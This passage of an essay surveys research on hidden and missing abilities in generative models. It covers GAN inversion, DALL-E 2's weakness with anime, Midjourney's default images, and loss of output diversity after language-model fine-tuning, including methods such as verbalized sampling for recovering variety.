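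In both collections, supplying such facts worked clearly better than supplying filler of about the same length. These prompts came from the model's own earlier output, so nobody had to know anything about Nepal to write them. In this respect, they are better evidence of an ability than a prompt a user has rewritten many times.

The method works less well when the model writes down something false. In one collection, 41 per cent of answers were correct when every factual claim in the reasoning was true, compared with 26 per cent when at least one was false. Difficult questions could produce both false claims and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, and those with false claims still did worse. Keeping only the attempts that made factual claims, all of them true, would have raised accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent, but checking the claims required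 a model with web search.

*Thinking to Recall* presents these results as support for the hidden knowledge reported in *Inside-Out*. Both studies used the same four kinds of question but tested different models, so it remains unclear whether reasoning would recover the particular answers that the probe ranked first. A direct test would take questions that a model answered wrongly in all 1,000 samples, split them by whether the probe ranked the true answer first, and have the model answer them again with reasoning. If the probe detects knowledge that the model can use, reasoning should recover many more answers in the group where the probe succeeded. If reasoning recovers equally few in both groups, the probe has found only an ability to recognise answers, or a pattern that the probe learned from its own training.

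## Image generators with real gaps

Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder than bringing out a hidden one, because however many prompts fail, the next might work. Many generative adversarial networks (GANs) avoid this difficulty because they take no prompt. Such a network learns to turn random numbers into new pictures of one kind of scene, for example bedrooms. If its bedrooms contain no lamps, the wording of a prompt can't be the reason.

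### Counting objects

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, compared 10,000 pictures from a GAN with 10,000 of the real photographs it was meant to imitate. A second network labelled every pixel in both sets with one of 336 kinds of object, such as "bed" or "curtain". The researchers then compared the average area each kind of object covered in each set.

WGAN-GP, the weakest of three GANs trained on bedroom images, generated too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN, the best, generated about the right number of those but too few doors, wardrobes and people. Progressive GAN came in between. A Progressive GAN trained on church images generated too few people, cars and fences.

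To sum up the differences in one number, Bau and colleagues used a relative of the Fréchet inception distance:

$$\text{FSD} = \lVert\mu_g-\mu_t\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_t-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_g$ and $\mu_t$ are the average areas in the generated and training pictures, and $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_t$ describe how the areas vary together. WGAN-GP scored 428.4, Progressive GAN 85.2 and StyleGAN 22.6. Two random samples of real bedrooms scored 5.57 against each other, so sampling noise alone does not explain even StyleGAN's score.

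If an object appears in none of 10,000 pictures, its rate is below about 0.03 per cent by the rule of 3/n. This limit applies to all ordinary use of the GAN, because the GAN takes no prompt. But the GAN might still be able to draw the object, even if it almost never does.

### Rebuilding a real photograph

Inversion addresses this. The tester takes a real photograph $x$ that contains the missing object and searches for the input $z$ from which the generator $G$ comes closest to rebuilding it:

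$$z^* = \arg\min_z\, \ell(G(z),x)$$

where $\ell$ measures the difference between two pictures. If even the best input gives a church with nobody in front of it, the GAN probably can't draw the people.

However, the search itself may have failed. Bau and colleagues checked this by inverting 100 pictures that the GAN had generated, so an input that reproduced each picture exactly was known to exist. Earlier search methods could not find these inputs in a 15-layer network.

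To make the search easier, the researchers skipped the first few layers and looked for an internal state that the remaining layers would turn into the photograph. Everything the network makes passes through those remaining layers, so if they can't make a picture from any internal state, the whole network can't make it either. This search rebuilt the GAN's own pictures almost perfectly.

When the researchers tested a GAN on real photographs of churches, it left out large human figures and fences. It drew the scene as if they had never been there, rather than blurring or deforming them. A GAN trained on bedrooms turned a dining table with a white cloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

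A lack of training data can't explain why the GAN leaves people out, because people were more common in the church photographs than some things it did draw, such as fountains. A more likely explanation is that a GAN is trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real, and a church without people looks more realistic than one with badly drawn people.

This evidence is not quite proof. The search started from a guess and penalised internal states far from those the early layers would produce, so it may have missed an unusual state that would have produced a person. The check on the GAN's own pictures doesn't rule this out, because few of those pictures contain people. Still, the object counts and the inversions are different methods and show the same things missing, which is much better evidence than failed attempts alone.

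A successful reconstruction would have shown less, because the later layers might rebuild a person from an internal state that the early layers never produce. In that case, the complete GAN still couldn't draw one. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest searching only over the network's real inputs to show what it can do.

### A face generator that rebuilds cars

*Image2StyleGAN* (Abdal, Qin and Wonka, 2019) shows that a successful search for an image can be misleading evidence of a generator's abilities. The paper describes a search for inputs that would make a StyleGAN trained only on photographs of human faces reproduce 25 pictures of faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings. The search produced recognisable copies of all five kinds of picture. The final error, in the paper's units, was 0.31 for faces, 0.74 for cats, 1.27 for cars and 3.45 for paintings.

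StyleGAN converts its random input into a code of 512 numbers and normally feeds that same code into the network at 18 places. Abdal and colleagues got poor results when they searched for a single code. They then let the search choose a separate code for each place, which gave it 9,216 numbers (18 × 512) to adjust. Ordinary sampling would never produce these combinations because it uses the same code at every place.

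Abdal and colleagues blended pairs of codes to test whether the network represented a rebuilt car as a car. A blend of two faces gave another convincing face. Blends of two pictures from another category failed, and blends across categories showed the outlines of human faces. The researchers suspect that the early layers still produced a face and the later ones painted a car over it. They conclude that "only the embedding of faces is semantically meaningful".

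Training did help, because the same search worked badly on a StyleGAN with random weights. The network had probably learned to draw edges, textures and colours, which cars and faces share. Abdal and colleagues also tried StyleGANs trained on cars and on cats, and got worse reconstructions than from the face generator, which they attribute to the lower quality of those training pictures. Reconstruction quality therefore seems a poor measure of what a generator has learned, since it would imply that the face generator had learned more about cars than a generator trained only on cars.

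The church GAN may have failed where the face generator succeeded because Bau and colleagues adjusted only the early part of the network and left the rest as trained. Abdal and colleagues controlled the input to every layer, including those that draw fine detail. But success is weaker evidence that a model has an ability when the search has more freedom, just as it is when the description is very detailed.

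Diffusion models can give the search more freedom. According to *A Sampling-Based Domain Generalization Study with Diffusion Generative Models* (2023), a model trained only on a small set of dog faces can accurately reconstruct people, churches and astronomical data. The method runs denoising in reverse to turn a picture into starting noise, then runs it forwards again. In a model that works directly on pixels, the starting noise contains as many numbers as the picture, so it can store the whole picture. A perfect copy is then almost no evidence of what the model has learned. Blending or slightly changing the starting noise, as Abdal and colleagues did with codes, would be a better test.

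### Counting concepts in models that take prompts

Counting works better than inversion for diffusion models. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, took 10,000 captioned pictures from the web and gave the captions to four open generators. They used a network that had learned to break pictures into 32,000 visual features, or concepts, rather than a fixed list of objects, and compared how strongly each concept was present in the real and generated pictures.

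All four generators tended to leave concepts out more than they exaggerated them. The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, while the exaggerated ones included palm trees and wooden backgrounds. The generators did worst on concepts that were rare in the real pictures, but rarity can't be the only cause. All four had been trained on the same large collection, yet Kandinsky left out a pan that the other three drew. Across all concepts, the gaps of two versions of Stable Diffusion had a correlation of 0.82, while the gaps of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a correlation of only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's.

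These models take prompts, so a failure may come from the prompt rather than a missing ability. Some captions were vague or wrong, and a generator can't be expected to draw a bird feeder that the caption doesn't mention. The white documents are a stronger case because the caption explicitly asked for the white and none of the four models produced it, although each model had only one try with one wording.

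Gwern suspects that DPO, a kind of preference training, makes image generators collapse. In the study, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced pictures whose concepts were closer to those in the real pictures when it had been trained with DPO than when it hadn't. This is mild evidence that such training doesn't necessarily remove content. But the study generated only one picture per caption, so it can't show whether several pictures from the same caption would have looked alike.

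### DALL-E 2 and anime

OpenAI presented DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and users soon noticed that it was bad at anime (Japanese animation). Gwern collected examples in a forum thread. Prompts for Asuka, a red-haired pilot in the series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, produced what looked like Western illustrations or computer graphics, without her hair clips or pilot's suit. Prompts that mentioned manga (Japanese comics) produced photographs of printed volumes with a red-haired girl on the cover. When someone asked for a photograph of a man hugging a pillow with an anime girl on it, the image of the man was excellent, but Gwern described the girl as "kindergarten drawing level".

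Anime is very common on the web, and DALL-E 2 could draw subjects that had perhaps a handful of pictures online, so Gwern asked how a model trained on web images could have missed the style. By his account, someone at OpenAI answered that DALL-E 2 had not trained on much anime, but that CLIP had learned about it from the internet. Gwern complained that this avoided the question of why the training images contained so little anime.

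CLIP is a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, and it was one part of DALL-E 2. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, describe how the parts fit together:

$$P(x\mid y)=P(x\mid z,y)\,P(z\mid y)$$

$y$ is the caption, $x$ is the picture and $z$ is the list of numbers CLIP uses to represent the picture. One network, the prior, predicts $z$ from the caption, and another, the decoder, generates a picture from $z$. For the version in the paper, OpenAI trained CLIP on about 650 million pictures. It trained the prior and the decoder on only about 250 million of these, because including the rest had made the results worse in early tests. The version OpenAI released used a larger collection, filtered for attractiveness and safety. These totals don't show how much anime each part was trained on, but they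 make OpenAI's answer plausible.

A system built like this can recognise a style it can't draw. A probe on CLIP's internal states might identify anime almost perfectly, and a tester could wrongly conclude that DALL-E 2 had a hidden ability to produce it. In a describe-and-regenerate test, such a system would write a good description and draw a bad picture from it. The cause would be a real gap in the drawing part, which neither prompting nor reversing preference training could repair.

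The opposite mismatch between the parts can also occur. Ramesh and colleagues used a photograph of an apple with "iPod" written on a label. As a classifier, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98 per cent and the apple 0.02 per cent. But when the decoder generated images from CLIP's representation of the same photograph, it usually produced apples and never iPods, so the representation still contained information about the apple.

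A tester could locate the gap in DALL-E 2 by giving the decoder CLIP's representation of a real anime picture, which bypasses the caption and the prior. DALL-E 2's feature for making variations of a picture worked roughly this way. Gwern tried it, along with the editing tool, on a parody that combined a scene from *Evangelion* with the American cartoon *King of the Hill*, and called the results "garbage". This suggests that the gap is in the decoder, but the evidence is weak because it was one informal attempt and DALL-E 2 was also poor at *King of the Hill*.

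Gwern suspected that OpenAI's filters had removed anime from DALL·E 2's training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company removed violent and sexual pictures with classifiers set to catch nearly all of them, even if that meant many false alarms. The classifiers removed about 5 per cent of all pictures, most of them harmless. The filters cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14 per cent and of "man" by 6 per cent. OpenAI also removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the collection. Gwern's theory is that the classifiers flagged anime in general as sexual because some of it is, and that deduplication then removed much of the rest because the network rated anime pictures as similar.

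If anime had made up 2 per cent of the pictures, the filters could have removed all of it and still cut only 5 per cent of the total. But OpenAI's account doesn't mention anime, so the theory that filtering caused the weakness remains a guess. OpenAI could have tested it easily by counting the word "anime" in captions before and after filtering, as it did with "woman". It had also trained two otherwise identical models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, to check its filters. Giving both models anime prompts would have shown directly whether filtering was the cause.

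The best evidence available to outsiders that DALL-E 2 lacked anime training data came from Stable Diffusion. That model was smaller and cheaper and was trained on less filtered web images, yet it drew anime far better, so anime was not too difficult for image generators of the time. DALL-E 2's errors also suggest missing data. It responded to "manga" with photographs of books, and to some characters' names with photographs of people in costume. It had evidently learned what the words referred to, but mostly from pictures of things related to anime rather than from anime itself.

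The gap was only partial, and better prompts helped. One user got more reliable results by asking for screenshots from a film by the director Hayao Miyazaki than by asking for "the style of anime". DALL-E 2 drew the virtual singer Hatsune Miku well. Gwern noticed better anime from about the beginning of May 2022 and much better anime after a later upgrade. As with later versions of GPT-3, these improvements don't show what the original model could do.

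### Styles without names

Anime has a name that people can use in a prompt. In the essay *Can DALL·E Create New Styles?*, Gwern considers styles that have no name. Users can't ask for such a style by name, and captions in the training data can't have taught the model a word for it. Random sampling might produce it once in millions or billions of pictures, and even then the user would probably not recognise it. Gwern imagines someone who has never heard of Impressionism seeing Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, finding it oddly blobby, and generating something else.

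Such a style could be well within a model's ability yet never appear in a test. The essay suggests searching for it by working directly with the model's internal codes, for instance by looking for regions to which the model assigns high probability but that contain few real pictures. Users of DALL-E 2 couldn't do this because OpenAI gave them no access to the codes. People with more access to other models sometimes found images that had no name. One person found a disturbing old woman, later called Loab, by asking a generator for the opposite of a prompt. The woman kept appearing when that person combined her picture with others.

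Prompts can describe brushwork, colour and shape without naming a movement, so the argument is too strong if it means that no prompt could produce an unnamed style. Gwern's later proposal for Nano Banana Pro relies on such descriptions. But the describe-and-regenerate test starts from an existing picture, so it can't reveal styles that nobody has seen.

In a 2026 follow-up essay, *Style-Aware Generative Models*, Gwern writes that image generators can in some sense produce every possible style, because almost any picture has a code from which they can rebuild it. The face generator's cars show how weak that sense is. He thinks inventing a style also requires a history and people who take the style up. He credits DALL-E 3 with one accidental invention, the glossy look of the "Shrimp Jesus" pictures that spread online, and attributes it to preference training that made the model's outputs too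 similar.

### Midjourney's default pictures

An image generator always returns a picture, even for a word it has never learned. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) studied what Midjourney draws in such cases. They call a picture a default image if close variants of it appear for several unrelated prompts.

The researchers wrote 130 short prompts that Midjourney was unlikely to recognise, after checking how rare the terms were in a searchable collection of 5.8 billion captioned pictures. The prompts included invented names, misspelt words such as "tractoajrte", web addresses, abbreviations, and ordinary words in Finnish and Tagalog. Midjourney 6.1 made four pictures for each prompt, 520 in total. Two of the researchers sorted the pictures by eye and found ten default images. One, which they named Lady-Birdhead, shows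 a woman with a bird on her head in place of a hat.

The researchers then looked for the same thing in ordinary use. They collected 189,432 prompts of at most 25 characters that people had posted between July 2022 and March 2025, along with the 757,728 resulting pictures. Software grouped pictures that looked alike. It discarded a group if one word occurred in at least half of its prompts, or if the prompts were too close in meaning, since "dog" and "labrador" ought to produce similar pictures. This left 4,715 groups containing 36,243 pictures, about 4.8 per cent of all the pictures collected. That share depends heavily on these cut-offs and on the choice of short prompts, so it isn't an estimate for Midjourney as a whole.

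None of the ten original default images turned up in this larger collection, probably because the researchers had used the same starting noise for all 130 prompts, whereas Midjourney's users normally get random noise. When the researchers changed the noise but kept the prompt, they got different default images that shared only some motifs. Part of the resemblance in the first experiment therefore came from the noise. The researchers could have controlled for this by running 130 familiar words with the same noise and counting how many pictures looked alike.

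A default image is fairly good evidence that the prompt gave the model very little information, but much weaker evidence that the model lacks the concept. The Tagalog words *bata* ("child"), *aso* ("dog") and *apoy* ("fire") produced overlapping sets of default images, though Midjourney readily draws all three things when prompted in English. The Finnish word *kinkku* ("ham") also triggered default images. In these cases the model lacks a connection between a word and something it can draw. "Tractoajrte" names no concept that the model could lack, and it is unclear what a correct picture of "absolute ownership", a phrase the researchers also tried, would look like.

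When prompted for *pagpag*, a Filipino dish made from scavenged leftovers, Midjourney produced a painting of a woman whose face was hidden by a cloud. The model may never have learned what the dish looks like, or it may have learned to associate the dish's appearance with other words. Prompting it with an English description of the dish would help show which explanation is right, as would giving it a photograph of the dish and requesting a different view. The researchers had no access to Midjourney's training data, and they note that the company may rewrite prompts before the model receives them, so they can't be sure that the model alone is responsible for the result.

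A real gap can also exist without any default image. In longer prompts, Midjourney usually drew the words it had learned and left out the rest. For a survey of 48 people, the researchers took a prompt for a woman with a black raven on her head, replaced "raven" with the invented word "Greagoft", and showed the resulting picture with the original prompt. Participants rated it 4.9 out of 7 on average, slightly above the 4.6 they gave a picture made from another, unaltered prompt. The Greagoft picture looked almost as if it contained a raven, so most people had no reason to suspect that Midjourney had never been given the word "raven".

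Default images can be attractive and easy to mistake for a response to the prompt. Midjourney's early versions often drew floating islands by default, so the one Borretti admired in his picture of two Persian poets may have had little to do with his prompt.

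## Language models that repeat themselves after preference training

Like Midjourney, chatbots have defaults, and they often use them even when the question is clear. Gwern blamed preference training for the dull pictures of new image models. That explanation is easier to test on language models, because some developers publish both the base model and the finished one.

### "Are bugs real?"

In November 2022 a pseudonymous researcher called Janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, described the problem in *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Janus repeatedly asked text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, "are bugs real?" at temperature 1. It gave nearly the same reply each time, that the question had no one answer. The model often gave its chosen tokens a probability above 99 per cent.

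Janus then changed some words in the middle of a reply and let the model continue from there. The continuation fit the change for a sentence or so, then usually returned to the same ending, that individuals must decide for themselves whether bugs are real. Janus calls such an ending an attractor and found none in davinci. The post also includes a more extreme case from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI had accidentally trained a GPT model too strongly toward positive text, and every story it continued ended up at a wedding party.

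Some of these failures disappeared with a better prompt. When Janus asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. But when Janus made the prompt look like a Python programming session, text-davinci-002 spread its probability more evenly than davinci did. Another user had concluded that GPT-3 had no idea what letters look like, because it described them all with similar rectangles and lines. Janus suspected that the model was text-davinci-002, and got fairly accurate descriptions from it after giving it examples that described each letter differently. In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, Gwern complains that people make the same mistake with fiction when they take the dull style that chatbots get from training as a measure of how well language models can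 write.

In the original title of the post, Janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common version of preference training. Eleven days later Janus corrected this in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. People had written some of the examples, and the rest were model outputs that people had given top marks. Janus had discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had corrected the assumption that OpenAI had used RLHF.

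A 2023 follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF, some of which gave more varied outputs than base models. Training a model to imitate good examples can therefore be enough to make it repeat itself, although human ratings had helped to choose the examples. Janus had also compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, which was probably not its base model, so the two may have differed for reasons unrelated to the later training.

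### Counting different answers

To measure collapse over many prompts, researchers have to decide when two answers count as the same. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NOVELTYBENCH*, treat two answers as different if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different names would therefore count as the same. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on them. The classifier agreed with their judgement on 79 per cent of 100 new pairs, though the paper's appendix gives this figure as 71 per cent.

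Twenty models each answered 1,100 prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle", ten times at temperature 1. On average, GPT-4o gave 2.9 different answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. In five sample replies about the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid every time. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, gave 6.7 different answers, but many of them were poor. On a second score, which credits each new answer according to its quality, Llama 3.2 1B got 2.8 out of 10 and GPT-4o got 3.3.

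Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and as a group they gave more varied answers than most of the models. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each person answered once while each model answered repeatedly. Someone who was asked eight times about the best car would probably name the same car each time, and the researchers accept that users may sometimes want this consistency from a model.

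When the researchers instead kept each model's earlier answers in the conversation and asked it for another, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro gave about as many different answers as the eight people. The models must have had these answers available, even though independent samples rarely contained them. But all 20 models had already been through later training, so *NoveltyBench* can't show whether that training had narrowed their answers.

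*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares answers by cosine similarity, which Cao and colleagues used for pictures and which doesn't need human labels. The researchers asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor involving time, and reported two main clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Over a larger set of open-ended prompts, the average similarity between answers from the same model was typically above 0.8. They concluded that language models are converging on the same ideas and could narrow human creativity.

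Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined answers from 43 models that the original researchers had shared. They had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90 per cent of the answers, a thief in 4.5 per cent and weaving in 3.3 per cent, so there was one dominant metaphor, not two, and many rare ones. Time was also an unusually favourable example for the original claim, because answers about it were among the least varied in new tests of 12 topics.

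Schaeffer and colleagues also question what a similarity of 0.8 means. Two answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river and a thief, typically score about 0.7, compared with about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these same-prompt pairs with different ideas score above 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of all pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8. Some convergence remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

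Neither study measured how often people given the same prompts would write about a river, one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them.

They also report an effective number of ideas, which takes into account how common each idea is. If idea $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the answers, the effective number is

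$$N = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Three equally common ideas give an $N$ of 3. If one idea dominates, $N$ is close to 1 however many rare ideas there are. Among 617 newer answers that each used a single metaphor for time, $N$ was 1.86. An $N$ this low therefore doesn't mean that a model has only two ideas, and it can't show whether the rare ones used to be more common.

### A preference for familiar text

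Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a reason why preference training would make common answers more common. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If the people who rate a model's answers share this tendency, they will give slightly higher ratings to typical text even when it is no better. The researchers write the reward as

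$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer $y$ really is, and $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the base model, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. The number $\alpha$ is the strength of the preference for typical text. (They also include a noise term, which cancels out because it depends only on the prompt.)

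The ideal preference-trained model multiplies each answer's base probability by an exponential of its reward. Putting the new reward into that formula gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\lambda}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the base model. (It is the inverse of the $\beta$ in the formula from Dierking and colleagues.) The exponential of $(\alpha/\lambda)\log \pi_{\text{base}}$ is just $\pi_{\text{base}}$ to the power $\alpha/\lambda$. Multiplying it by the $\pi_{\text{base}}$ already in the formula adds 1 to the power. Whenever raters have any preference for typical text, $\gamma$ is above 1, and answers that were already likely gain at the expense of the others.

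Suppose a base model knows four equally good jokes about coffee and tells them 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. If $\gamma$ is 5, each share is raised to the fifth power and the results are scaled to add up to 100 per cent:

| Joke | Base model | Fifth power | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.01024 | 79% |
| B | 30% | 0.00243 | 19% |
| C | 20% | 0.00032 | 2.5% |
| D | 10% | 0.00001 | 0.08% |

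The effective number of jokes falls from 3.6 to 1.8, though the model can still produce all four. Joke D now appears about once in 1,300 samples. A fifth joke that the base model produced once in 1,000 samples would now appear about once in 13 trillion. The trained model could still produce it, but in practice nobody would see it by repeating the same prompt.

To check whether raters have this preference, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and measured how typical each answer was under two base models. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65, both clearly above zero. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the problem if most raters share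 the preference.

With an $\alpha$ of 0.57, a $\gamma$ of 5 requires a $\lambda$ of about 0.14. But the measured $\alpha$ may not be the right value for the formula, because the researchers measured each answer's typicality per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. If "per token" means an average over the tokens, the $\alpha$ for a 100-token answer would be about a hundred times smaller. The HelpSteer result is therefore much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

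The formula also implies that when several answers are equally good, the base model's favourite should stay the favourite, because raising probabilities to a power keeps them in the same order. But in Janus's tests with random numbers, the numbers text-davinci-002 favoured seemed unrelated to those favoured by davinci or by the model more likely to be its base. It is also hard to see why raters would think 97 a better random number than 42. The formula may not apply to text-davinci-002, since OpenAI hadn't trained it with RLHF, but a preference for familiar text can't be the only cause of collapse.

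### Asking for five jokes at once

If a model nearly always tells its most likely joke, users can get more variety by asking for something whose most likely form is varied. For example, the most likely list of five jokes contains five different jokes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask for five answers together with the probability of each, a method they call verbalized sampling. They suggest that asking for probabilities leads the model to reproduce the mixture of answers it learned in pretraining.

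*Verbalized Sampling* tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, on jokes, stories and poems, drawing 30 texts for each prompt. The table gives average scores from the version of the paper submitted for review. Measured variety is 100 per cent minus the average similarity of two texts. People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Texts | One at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
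|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes, measured variety | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Stories, measured variety | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Poems, measured variety | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Jokes, rated by people | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Stories, rated by people | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Poems, rated by people | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list produces nearly 90 per cent of the gain in measured variety, so the probabilities add little. They matter more for stories, where people saw almost no improvement from a plain list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) leaves verbalized sampling out of its main experiments because it did no better than asking for all the answers at once. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage was 93 per cent when asked for all the answers, 87 per cent when also asked for probabilities, and 78 per cent with the original verbalized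 sampling prompt. Llama 8B did about equally well with the first two prompts.

The scores also can't show whether a model has regained its variety or is repeating the same list. Suppose a model told the same five jokes every time someone asked for five. Six requests would produce each joke six times, and 83 per cent of all pairs among the thirty jokes would consist of two different jokes. The score would look excellent despite the repetition. To rule this out, a tester should compare only answers from separate requests, for example by taking one joke at random from each list.

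### How much of the base model's variety returns

One experiment in *Verbalized Sampling* measures the variety of a model's poems at successive stages of training, using versions of Llama 3.1 70B from Tulu 3, a family of open models. The base model's poems had a variety of 45.4 per cent. When the researchers asked for one poem at a time, this fell to 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8 per cent after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30 per cent throughout.

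The researchers say that verbalized sampling retained 66.8 per cent of the base model's variety after DPO, compared with 23.8 per cent when the model was asked for a single poem. The 66.8 per cent figure is correct, but it makes the recovery sound larger than it was because it includes variety that DPO hadn't removed. Training had reduced variety by 34.6 points, and verbalized sampling restored about 19.5 of them, or 56 per cent of the loss. The remaining loss doesn't necessarily mean fewer good poems, since some of the base model's variety may have come from text that was off topic or made little sense.

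About 70 per cent of the fall happened during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The proposed preference for familiar text acts through those pairs, so it can explain at most the later fall from 20.8 to 10.8, unless people also favoured familiar text when choosing the fine-tuning examples. This agrees with the correction to Janus's post. However, supervised fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, it can raise or lower a model's variety towards that of its target data.

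More variety is only useful if the new answers are good. On 40 questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a US state", verbalized sampling produced a wider range of answers, nearly all of them correct. The benefit was less clear in creative writing, where both plain lists and the basic form of verbalized sampling lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models.

In a more practical test, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each method, had another model solve them, and trained three smaller models on the results. Without this training, the small models averaged 32.8 per cent on standard tests. Training on questions written one at a time lowered the average to 30.6 per cent, while questions from plain lists raised it to 34.3 per cent and those from verbalized sampling to 36.1 per cent. Random mistakes are unlikely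 to have helped the small models, so at least some of the added variety was useful.

Asking for originality does less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about" a topic, such as a request to avoid clichés. All five made the answers look more varied on a network's measure of similarity. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0 with the best rewordings, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of answers that the labelling model couldn't assign to any one idea also rose, from 20 per cent to around 40 per cent. These answers could be original metaphors or muddled ones, and a measure of similarity can't distinguish the two.

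### Adding random words

*Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* (Luo, King and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called recoding-decoding, which leaves less of the choice to the model. The software puts a random common noun before the prompt, in a phrase such as "Related to FOOD", and starts each new sentence of the answer with the first three letters of a random common word. The model completes the sentence, the software picks another noun and another three letters, and the process repeats. Asked for a topic in world history, the model produced "Pasta and the silk road" from "FOOD" and "Pas", and "Tibetan sky burials" from "SKY" and "Tib". Afterwards, a language model corrects the spelling and grammar.

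The researchers asked GPT-5.1 for five interesting battlefields in world history 1,000 times. Ordinary sampling produced only 19 different battlefields, all in Europe and America, among them Waterloo and Gettysburg. Recoding-decoding produced 1,307, including all 19. By the rule of 3/n, each of the other 1,288 had less than about a 0.3 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary answer. Someone who judged the model's knowledge from the 1,000 ordinary answers would have missed nearly 99 per cent of the battlefields it could name.

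The researchers also used the 100 prompts from *NoveltyBench* and counted how often five answers to a prompt were all different. All five differed for 95 per cent of prompts with recoding-decoding, 85 per cent with verbalized sampling, 82 per cent with the human answers and 15 per cent with ordinary sampling.

"Tib" suggests Tibet, but the model has to supply the sky burials, so the random letters don't contain the answer in the way that a very detailed description of a picture can. The method is good evidence that GPT-5.1 has much more knowledge than it shows. It is no evidence that the model can vary its own answers, because the software makes the random choices. Each sentence starts from one of 2,000 nouns and one of several thousand word beginnings, and the model may respond to any given combination much the same way each time.

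It is also unclear how many of the new answers are true. A checker judged 98 per cent of the battlefield answers relevant, but a relevant answer can still name a battle that never took place. Luo and colleagues considered having a model correct the facts as well as the grammar, but decided against it because the corrections could easily turn unusual answers back into conventional ones. One of their own examples is wrong. They asked Llama 2 for book topics on eighteenth-century world history and followed some of its less likely first words, including "Second", which led to the Second Sino-Japanese War, which began in 1937. They list it among the relevant topics that ordinary sampling misses.

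Luo and colleagues did not compare GPT-5.1 with its base model, which OpenAI hasn't released. Preference training may have made the missing battlefields rare, or they may always have been rare because people write far more about Waterloo.

### What base models still do better

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that later training takes something away. West and Potts compared the base version of Llama 3.1, at two sizes, with four versions given further training. One had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other three also had some form of preference training. All four started from the same base model, so the later training probably caused any differences from it.

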